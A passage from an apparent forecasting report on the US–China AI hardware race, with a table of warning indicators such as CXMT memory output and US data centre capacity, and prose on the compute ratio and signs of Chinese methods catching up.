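| High-bandwidth memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker | About 30,000 wafers a month | Output stays below the 55,000 forecast for the end of 2027 | Output passes 100,000 before the end of 2028 |
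| New American data centre capacity | 24 GW due in 2027 | Sites open on time | Sites stand finished without power |
| Months between equal scores on private tests | 4 to 8 | The gap lengthens on an unchanged test | The gap shortens on an unchanged test |
| Training on Chinese chips alone | A trillion-parameter model, by Meituan's account | Leading laboratories still need Nvidia | A frontier model comes from Chinese chips |
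| Beijing's policy on foreign chips | Case-by-case approval | The restrictions continue | China accepts every chip it can get |

The ratio of American to Chinese compute is the best single measure of the hardware lead, but even a large change takes time to matter. To close a ninefold gap in four years, China's annual growth factor would have to be 1.7 times America's. If American compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, China's would have to grow 5.7-fold a year, several times its present rate. Memory production would give the earliest warning of such growth, since several months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China's share of the world's AI compute, measured by power, will rise from 11 percent to only about 15 percent in 2031. Europe's share is too small to affect the comparison.

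Methods are harder to track. The best available sign is how much compute a Chinese laboratory needs to match an American model. If that amount fell suddenly, outsiders could not easily tell whether the laboratory had stolen a method, distilled an American model or found a better method itself. The lead would shrink in each case, but better security would have prevented only the theft.
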